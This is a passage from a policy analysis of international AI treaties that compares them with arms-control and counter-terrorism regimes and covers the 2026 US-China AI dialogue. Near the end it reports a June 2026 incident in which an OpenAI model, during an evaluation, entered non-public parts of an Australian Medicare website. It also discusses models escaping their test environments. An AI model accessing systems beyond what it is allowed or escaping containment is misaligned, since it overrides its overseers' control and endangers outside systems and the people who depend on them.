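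The FATF's record also shows why the threat of losing market access may not make the largest countries comply. In 2016 its assessors rated the United States non-compliant with the standard on identifying companies' real owners, and in 2019 they gave China the same rating. The FATF put neither on its public lists of deficient countries. Listing depends on more than one rating, so this does not prove favouritism. But few governments could afford to stop buying American or Chinese goods, and both countries would know this if an AI organisation threatened to withhold a certificate.

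Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because testing a car part for strength would not show whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to military laboratories. The ban would put little pressure on a government that wanted a dangerous model for its own use, since that government would not need foreign customers.

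A single certificate for a whole country would also hide differences between its regions. In China, these can be large.

### When a regulator cannot be independent

The campaign group ControlAI proposed a much stricter treaty in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators, protected from political interference, would enforce the rules and could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

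One critique of the plan is that Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party and may be unable to resist a ministry or company that the leadership favours. A regulator might begin by overlooking some under-reporting and end up helping to hide a forbidden project. The critique cites Ant Group, a financial technology company whose record share sale the authorities halted in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start. The case suggests that politics can decide what regulators do, but it also shows how quickly the Chinese government can stop a powerful company. Governments would need that ability to enforce a treaty that limits AI training.

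Local governments are another weak point. Their leaders gain from growth and investment, so they may protect a laboratory that brings money and prestige to the province. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province could similarly delay an AI inspection or filter the information that reaches the national regulator. A company might also evade the rules without local help, for example by training several models below the licensing limit and then merging them, though companies anywhere could try this.

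The critique's main proposal is to replace the requirement of independence with requirements for competence, transparency and outside verification. Its model is China's civil nuclear industry, where the national regulators belong to Party-led ministries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also carries out inspections. The change is sensible, but the precedent is weaker than it looks. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA can select only from those. The United States has a similar arrangement. The industry's good safety record also shows mainly that the Chinese government does not want reactor accidents, whereas an AI treaty would have to work even when a government wanted what the treaty forbids.

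The critique recommends countering local obstruction with more central control and with foreign experts who would observe local officials while supplying equipment and training. Central teams helped against polluters because Beijing wanted cleaner air, but they would not help if Beijing supported the laboratory. Presenting inspection as technical aid also seems a mistake, because the hosts would soon notice and could fairly complain of deception. An open right to visit sites is harder to negotiate, but inspectors can use it without hiding their purpose.

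The critique also suggests using the Party committees that many Chinese companies already have. A committee could make sure a private laboratory obeyed an order from Beijing. But it reports to the Party, so foreign governments could not rely on it to tell them about a breach that the Party had approved.

Regulators in the United States may not be independent either. The Commerce Department, which issued and then lifted the June order against Anthropic, answers to the president. American states also compete for data centres by offering tax breaks, which gives their officials some of the same incentives as officials in Hebei. A treaty clause requiring an "independent regulator" might therefore exclude both China and the United States, the two countries whose participation matters most. Even if both accepted the clause, other parties would still have to check whether the regulators do their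 jobs.

### An illustration: reporting large training runs in two countries

In an invented example, a treaty provides that "each party shall ensure that anyone planning a training run above the agreed size on its territory reports it to the treaty's secretariat 30 days in advance." State A passes a statute requiring developers to report to a regulator, which forwards the reports and can fine a company up to 1 billion dollars for hiding a run. State B passes no law, but a ministry orders developers and data centres to report to its provincial offices, and it can cut off the electricity or dismiss the managers of anyone who disobeys.

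Both countries can fulfil the duty, but an outside inspector would need different evidence in each.

| | State A: statute and fines | State B: administrative order |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the duty exists | The statute and its regulations | The order, every amendment and the list of recipients |
| Proof that officials apply it | The regulator's register, fines and staff numbers | Provincial reports, ministry records and penalties |
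| Likely legal gap | A court suspends the duty or lets a company withhold trade secrets | The ministry exempts a state project in a separate, secret order |
| Likely practical gap | The company treats the fine as a business cost | A provincial office protects a local developer |

In State A, much of the paperwork would be public, and companies could challenge the regulator openly. The inspector would still have to read the court files, because one successful appeal could free every developer from reporting without changing the statute. In State B, the inspector would need the right to see unpublished orders and to compare provincial reports with the ministry's records. If a province reported three runs and the ministry forwarded two, a central government official would have to explain the missing one.

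A real market-based country might have no such statute. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents in which an AI agent, during training or evaluation, takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The White House's Super Intelligence Force separately called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. An inspector could check whether companies followed this advice, but not whether the government would punish a company that ignored it.

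Documents alone would not reveal a run that nobody reported, so the inspector would also need physical evidence in both countries, from sources such as electricity use, chip deliveries and visits to data centres. Suppose each country has 100 large data centres, the inspector visits ten of them at random, and a visit always reveals a hidden run.

In State A, one company hides a run in one data centre, so the chance of finding it is 10 per cent. If hiding the run is worth 300 million dollars to the company, the fine does not deter it, because the expected penalty is only

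0.10 × 1 billion = 100 million dollars.

State A would have to triple the fine or the chance of detection just to make the company indifferent. An inspector should therefore consider both the size of the fine and how likely the regulator is to catch a company.

In State B, a provincial office helps local developers to hide runs in five data centres. The chance that ten random visits include at least one of them is

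1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91) ≈ 0.42,

or 42 per cent. A conspiracy of officials is thus easier to find than a single dishonest company, provided that the inspector chooses the sites. If the ministry chose them and knew about the hidden runs, the chance could fall to zero.

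## Weapons and terrorism treaties that work around a missing definition

Governments may agree on who must carry out a duty and still disagree about what it covers. Negotiators of several weapons and anti-terrorism treaties faced this problem and still wrote binding rules, which they tied to a purpose, a list, a date or an act. Advanced AI is harder to regulate by treaty than most weapons, because one model has many uses, anyone with a copy can make more, and private companies build most of the leading systems.

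### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 restricts germs by purpose instead of listing forbidden ones. In Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion because it covers anything held for a forbidden purpose. A laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it would find it hard to justify keeping a tonne.

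When researchers assembled a poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002, this wording already covered any weapon made that way, so the parties did not have to amend the convention.

The convention has no inspectors, however. The Soviet Union, which had helped write it, ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The parties spent years drafting a protocol on inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors could expose company secrets and would still miss violations.

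The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar criterion and adds an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". States may use chlorine to treat water, for example, but may not put it in a bomb. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The criterion had not prevented the attack, but it helped investigators to call it a breach, and Syria could not defend itself by pointing out that chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical.

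A ban based on purpose would suit deliberate misuse of AI. Governments could promise never to develop or hold an AI system for designing biological weapons, and they would not have to define AI. Both conventions also require each government to apply the ban to people and companies on its territory, so a similar treaty would cover private developers.

A ban based on purpose is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model. A tonne of anthrax bacteria suggests a weapon, but one copy of a model may help a million students and a single poisoner, so the number of copies is no evidence of what their owners plan to do. Such a ban would also miss accidents, because a company that trains a model and then finds it can't control it probably had the peaceful purpose of selling a useful product.

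### Adding lists for the inspectors

Inspectors cannot visit every place that handles a toxic chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, that help them choose. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics. A company that handles enough of a listed chemical must declare its plant and may receive inspectors.

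The annex says that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A poison missing from the schedules is still a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one. Gaps in the schedules therefore do not legalize anything that the purpose rule forbids.

The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed, tested this arrangement. In March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same poison. None of these agents was on the schedules, although a Soviet chemist had revealed the programme in 1992. Using them as weapons was already illegal, but no state had to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals.

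In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed by consensus to add several families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed some of them, and Russia, which denied any part in the Salisbury attack, had proposed others. The additions, the first since the treaty took effect in 1997, came into force in June 2020.

Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. The purpose rule still applied to it.

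Combining a broad ban with separate lists is probably the most useful model for AI. A treaty could state its ban in broad terms that stay fixed, while officials updated a separate list that determined what developers had to report and where inspectors went. The chemical treaty also shows that inspections of private companies can work under different governance models. Inspectors visit plants in both the United States and China under the same rules, with procedures for protecting trade secrets. The American chemical industry supported ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out.

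AI models are harder to list than chemicals because they have no fixed structure. A laboratory can identify sarin by its structure, but a developer can train a listed model a little further, produce a different file with much the same abilities, and deny that it is the listed model. Lists would therefore work better for things that are hard to alter or copy, such as large data centres. Some dangerous techniques might not belong on a public list. Governments hesitated to discuss the Novichok formulas openly for fear of helping others to make them, and a detailed entry on how to remove a model's safeguards would carry the same risk.

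### A date instead of a political class

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most states from ever acquiring nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs while they negotiate towards disarmament. If the drafters had reserved this exception for "great powers" or "responsible states", they would have had to argue about which governments qualified. China would have been the hardest case, because Washington did not recognise its communist government, and Taiwan's government held the Chinese seat at the United Nations until 1971.

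Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids the argument by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964, so it qualified regardless of how others viewed its government, and it joined in 1992. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after the cutoff date, so no government could rush to test a bomb in order to qualify.

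The drawback is that the class cannot grow. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, so it has stayed out, as have Pakistan and Israel. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India anyway, under an exemption outside the treaty.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states that join it to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", because a device for digging canals would also destroy a city. Its drafters had foreseen the argument India made in 1974, when it called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The ban applies even to devices meant for peaceful purposes, which the biological and chemical weapons treaties exempt. This approach would suit any AI system that would be dangerous whatever its developer intended.

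An AI treaty could use a date to pick out the leading countries without judging how they govern. For example, it might require extra inspections in any country where, before 1 January 2026, a developer had released a model that passed an agreed test. Release would be a better trigger than training because, like a nuclear test, it is hard to hide.

A cutoff date would work much worse for deciding which countries may keep dangerous AI than it did for nuclear weapons. In 1968 a country without a nuclear weapon needed years of work and scarce materials to build one. A country that missed the cutoff in an AI treaty might download an open-weight model the same day, and its companies could develop it further. The treaty's list of privileged countries would then no longer match the countries that had the capability.

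### Forbidding one act at a time

Governments have tried to conclude a comprehensive UN convention against terrorism since India proposed a draft in 1996. They have mainly disagreed about whether it should cover people fighting a foreign occupation and whether it should cover the armed forces of states. Despite these disputes, they have made treaties about particular acts.

The Hague Convention of 1970 deals with hijacking and never mentions terrorism. Anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes it by force or intimidation commits an offence, whatever the motive. A government that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". The United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1971, because they could agree that hijacking was a crime without agreeing on which armed movements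 were legitimate. More than 180 states are now parties.

Later treaties cover other acts, including bombings (1997) and the financing of terrorism (1999). The financing convention forbids people to collect or provide money for crimes under nine earlier treaties listed in its annex. A general clause also covers killing or seriously injuring civilians to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. This clause comes close to defining terrorism, and it soon revived the old dispute. Egypt, Jordan and Syria declared that they did not regard armed struggle against foreign occupation as terrorism under the clause. Several other governments objected.

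The approach also leaves gaps, which governments often discover after an attack. When hijackers flew airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001, seizing the aircraft was already an offence under the Hague Convention, but no aviation treaty specifically covered using an airliner as a weapon. Governments closed that gap with the Beijing Convention, which they concluded in 2010 and which took effect in 2018.

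A treaty that forbids particular acts would suit an AI industry made up mainly of firms, since these conventions already work through national criminal law, which can apply to companies and their staff. Governments could agree to prosecute anyone who publishes the parameters of a model that has failed an agreed safety test, or who uses an AI agent to attack a hospital's computers. They would have to agree on the test, but would not need to define "frontier AI" or "superintelligence".

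The main weakness of this approach is that prosecution can come too late. Prosecutors can charge a hijacker after the aircraft lands, and the trial may deter other hijackers. If someone publishes a dangerous model, thousands of people may have copies before the police can act. Governments would have to forbid earlier steps, such as training the model without reporting it, and they would then have to decide again which models the rules cover.

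### Talking without a definition: autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human making each decision. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, blinding lasers and other arms. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group began without a definition of these weapons. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* called developing one a major obstacle to an international response, and Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements.

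Governments have mostly proposed definitions that fit their own arsenals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon's definition covers weapons that independently identify and destroy a target without manual human control, but classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only targets or "specific target groups" chosen by an operator. In 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon then did. In 2018 China told the group that these weapons are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few generals would want such weapons, so China could support a ban on using them and give up very little.

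Governments argued separately over the word "lethal". *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025), a report for a campaign group, describes a session in March 2025 where Russia said that lethality means at least the ending of lives and excludes damage to objects. Singapore wanted to cover only weapons "designed to kill". Norway objected that this would leave only anti-personnel weapons, whereas the laws of war also protect civilian objects. Governments also disagreed about whether a weapon must identify, select and engage targets on its own, or only do some of these. Switzerland was very sceptical of a text that required all three and was limited to lethal systems.

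An example of the effect of these differences is a drone, already held by some armies, that circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into a radar it finds. The operator chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

| Proposed by | What makes a weapon count | Would it cover the radar-hunting drone? |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
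| Pentagon | Identifies and destroys a target without manual human control | Probably, unless "enemy radars" is a target group that the operator selected |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Understands higher-level intent | No |
| China, 2018 | Has all five features, including that nobody can stop it | No |
| Russia, 2025 | Ends lives, at a minimum | Doubtful, since its target is equipment |
| Singapore, 2025 | Designed to kill | No |
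| Expert group, 2026 | Capable of finding and attacking a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention | Probably |

The wording in the last row took three years. The group's chair first tried to settle the dispute over lethality by keeping the word and explaining it. His September 2025 draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, explained "lethal" as able to cause death and said that a weapon used only to damage objects could still fit the description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), issued that December, dropped the explanation of "lethal" but kept the point about damage to objects. It described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention.

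In August 2026, South Korea asked for an explicit reference to lethal force, but Ireland thought this would upset the compromise, according to an automatic United Nations (2026) transcript. The final text, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". It also replaces "functionally integrated" with "operating together". EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that this second change may have greatly widened the description. In a modern military network, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply data to one.

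The group also considered and rejected tests based on what a system was designed for. Another United Nations transcript shows the chair stating before the adoption that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". Rejecting design tests was sensible for general-purpose technology, because such a test would exempt a delivery drone that a soldier later armed.

Capability is hard to define in software, however. Suppose a drone needs its operator's approval before it fires, but a programmer could remove that step in an hour. If "capable" refers to the installed software, the drone falls outside the description unless someone removes that step. If it refers to what the drone could do after a small change, the description covers a large share of modern armed drones. An AI treaty based on capabilities would have the same problem with a model that its developer could easily improve.

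One sentence in the description excludes weapons that attack only a target or "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. These weapons resemble the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class. Ireland warned of a loophole, because the operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target and not just a category. The group kept the original word order, but the chair recorded that the description still covers a weapon if a human chooses only a category and the system picks targets within it.

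Governments could accept this description partly because no duty yet depended on it. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. The experts had more trouble agreeing on rules. The December 2025 draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. On 3 September 2026 the chair told delegates that he had removed a paragraph because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the removal and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, according to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026).

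Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for further cuts. The final text has no references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to whether a system is predictable and explainable. The loss of the reference to design and development matters most for companies, because they do most of their work at that stage.

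### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the experts' text, ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed immediate negotiations on a set of rules, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the effort failed. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any of them could block the proposal.

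Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That report, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises an article in The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and that American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. It is less clear about Europe, describing European and NATO states as supporting or being open to a new protocol but listing Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding text.

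The missing definition was therefore only part of the problem. Governments agreed on a description in September but still could not agree in November to negotiate a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in between, Russia raised objections that a better definition would not have answered. It said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations transcript.

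The talks had some value because they brought American, Russian and Chinese officials together for more than a decade and eventually produced a shared description that negotiators can use. By September, 70 parties to the convention, more than half, supported negotiations, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots cited by Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations.

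Talks on frontier AI could also start with a working description that governments are free to change. But such talks would be a poor substitute for early limits, because developers can release several generations of models while diplomats are still discussing the first. Governments that want rules sooner could set a deadline after which the willing ones negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. More than 100 states have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

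### Do vague terms invite self-serving readings?

Governments exploit vague wording. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith" but sets no deadline. The five nuclear-weapon states say they comply, yet all still have nuclear weapons and some are building more. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to make terrorist acts serious crimes but did not define terrorism. UN human rights experts have since complained repeatedly that governments use broad terrorism laws against journalists and political opponents.

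States have also read precisely worded treaties in self-serving ways. After a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, Britain and the United States demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft let it prosecute its own nationals instead. Its reading was reasonable, but few people expected an honest trial, since investigators suspected the Libyan state itself. Libya gave up the men in 1999, after years of UN sanctions.

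A definition can also leave out conduct that many people would expect it to cover. The convention on financing terrorism defines "funds" at length. Ukraine argued before the International Court of Justice that the term included weapons Russia had allegedly supplied to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. In January 2024 the court disagreed and rejected most of Ukraine's claims under that convention, though it found that Russia had failed to investigate some alleged funders.

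The worst violation of these treaties was the Soviet anthrax programme, which officials hid rather than defending it as peaceful under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors might have made a difference, but a longer definition would not have.

Vague treaty terms do less harm when an official body can settle what they mean. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for "law enforcement", a term the treaty does not define. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that law enforcement does not include spraying chemicals like the one used in Moscow into the air. The decision came nineteen years after the siege, but under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons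 (CCW), Russia could have blocked it.

Russia could use an exception in that case, so it did not need to dispute the ban itself. American officials made a similar argument in 2001, when The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading anthrax. They called the work defensive. The drafters of an AI treaty could therefore keep a ban broad but write its exceptions narrowly. If they banned AI systems for attacking power grids and exempted defensive research, they should name the laboratories that may do the research and let inspectors visit them. Otherwise any government could keep an attack system by calling it a test of its own defences.

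## Defining advanced AI by name, capability or outcome

The Council of Europe's AI convention uses the OECD's broad technical definition. The United States and China have started a dialogue under a name that neither has defined. Campaigners for stricter rules want to ban AI with certain abilities or effects, such as AI that could escape human control.

### The OECD's definition

The OECD first defined an AI system in 2019 and revised the definition in November 2023. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's convention repeats the revised version almost word for word. An AI system is "machine-based" and has explicit or implicit objectives. From the input it receives, it infers what output to produce. The output may be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content, and it can influence an environment, whether physical or virtual. A final sentence adds that AI systems differ in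 how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

A simple spam filter that learns from examples meets this definition, and so does the most capable model of 2026.

| Element | Spam filter | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on a mail server | Runs on chips in a data centre |
| Objective | Explicit: separate junk from real mail | Partly implicit in the examples used for training |
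| Infers from input | Estimates from a message's words how likely it is to be junk | Works out a response to a user's request |
| Output | A decision about one message | Text, software or actions on other computers |
| Influence on an environment | Moves the message to the junk folder | May change or damage other computer systems |
| Autonomy and adaptiveness | No minimum | No minimum |

The two systems differ most in their autonomy, for which the definition sets no minimum.

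The word "infers" excludes some software. The convention's explanatory report contrasts AI with simpler programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a payroll program that multiplies hours by wages is not covered. But a 2024 OECD memorandum says that people can build an AI model by hand. The definition could therefore cover older "expert systems", which draw conclusions from rules that doctors or engineers wrote. Governments could disagree about such programs, though few treaties on advanced AI would depend on the answer.

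The broad definition suits a human rights treaty because simple systems can also contribute to rights abuses, and a treaty confined to frontier AI would not cover them. The Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, chose whom to check using a risk-scoring system far simpler than a modern chatbot.

Even a general definition can become outdated quickly. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and did not list "content" among the outputs. The OECD changed both points in 2023, after chatbots and image generators became popular. It could do this by amending a recommendation, whereas every party must accept an amendment to the convention.

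This definition is too broad to use alone in a training cap or licensing rule, because it covers every spam filter. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same definition, but its strictest duties on general-purpose models apply only to those that pose "systemic risk". The convention instead has governments match their measures to how severe and likely the harm is. Each government therefore decides which systems are advanced enough to need strict rules, a decision that the parties to a treaty on frontier AI would have to make together.

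### Two names for the US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They added an incident channel when Xi visited Washington in September, and each government then published its own account. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording on AI appears in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and in a report by the Greek site Infocom (2026). The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

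| | White House | Chinese release |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of the emerging technologies concerned | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed, to help de-escalate serious incidents | Agreed, for AI-related incidents |
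| Choice of term | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The main disagreement is over whether the two sides agreed on the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, and that China neither confirmed nor denied this. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", as translated in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. Two days later its spokesman still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that both leaders had agreed to the new name, but China seems to have agreed only that the US could use it.

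Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Trump uses it for AI in general. "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he asked other countries to adopt the name, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法* (2026) reports. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, now writes about "SI companies" and calls the model-sharing site Hugging Face an "SI platform". A treaty banning "super intelligence" would ban translation apps if it used the term in Trump's sense, but probably nothing that companies now sell if it used the researchers' definition.

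Using two names does little harm in a dialogue, since nobody can breach it. In a treaty with English and Chinese texts, Article 33 of the Vienna Convention would normally give both texts equal authority and presume that their terms have the same meaning. If one text covered "super intelligence" and the other *réngōng zhìnéng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, each government could defend the reading that suited it. The two governments have already done something similar with "strategic stability", a phrase they agreed on in May but, according to CFR, define differently.

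### What counts as an incident

The incident channel depends less on what the AI system is called, because officials would be reporting events, but they would still have to decide which events to report. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major developers to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

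The first step is unfinished, at least in the United States, where the federal practices published in October are voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but they normally have 15 days and report to a state office. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the channel to give swift warnings, but he could not warn the Chinese government about an accident that a company had not yet disclosed to the federal government.

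Experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the widest list, which includes unexpected behaviour by frontier models and the discovery of vulnerabilities.

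The choice of definition affects which incidents an agreement covers. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian website for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, the United States would have had to report the breach under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. If OpenAI had stopped the model after it broke out of its test environment but before it reached any outside website, only Xiao's list would have covered the incident.

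That last kind of incident would give the earliest warning, but governments have the most reason to keep it secret, because reporting it would reveal a weakness in one of their leading models to a rival. Triolo therefore expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A narrow threshold is more likely to survive a crisis, though it would exclude many near misses.

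The threshold should also not depend on intent. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. But when an agent enters a foreign power grid, the country that owns the grid cannot tell whether it was an accident or an attack, and a government that ordered an attack could report it as an accident. A duty to report any unauthorised entry above a certain level of seriousness would at least give officials a reason to call each other before they know the cause.

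It is unclear who would take the call. China's Commerce Ministry says Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and held a first round in September (*商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*). Senior officials can get decisions from their presidents, but a tariff dispute might interrupt the talks. Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which seems more practical because technical staff could keep answering when their ministers were not speaking.

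### What the November talks produced

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list either subject.

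After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

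The understanding on military AI has a similar gap. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent gives it two scopes in one sentence. He says humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

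The formal dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published a definition or a notification threshold by early December. Three days before the planned meeting, Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would be a more concrete question than what to call it.

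Some experts think the aim should be talks without a treaty. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want officials and technical experts to exchange methods without negotiating commitments. They suggest discussing a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts can compare tests for these risks without defining AI. The approach is reasonable for a first stage because the two governments trust each other so little, but it does not limit what either may build.

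### The objection to banning an outcome

Some campaigners want to ban AI systems defined by what they could do or what might result from them. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would also ban AI that can break out of the environment in which its developers run it.

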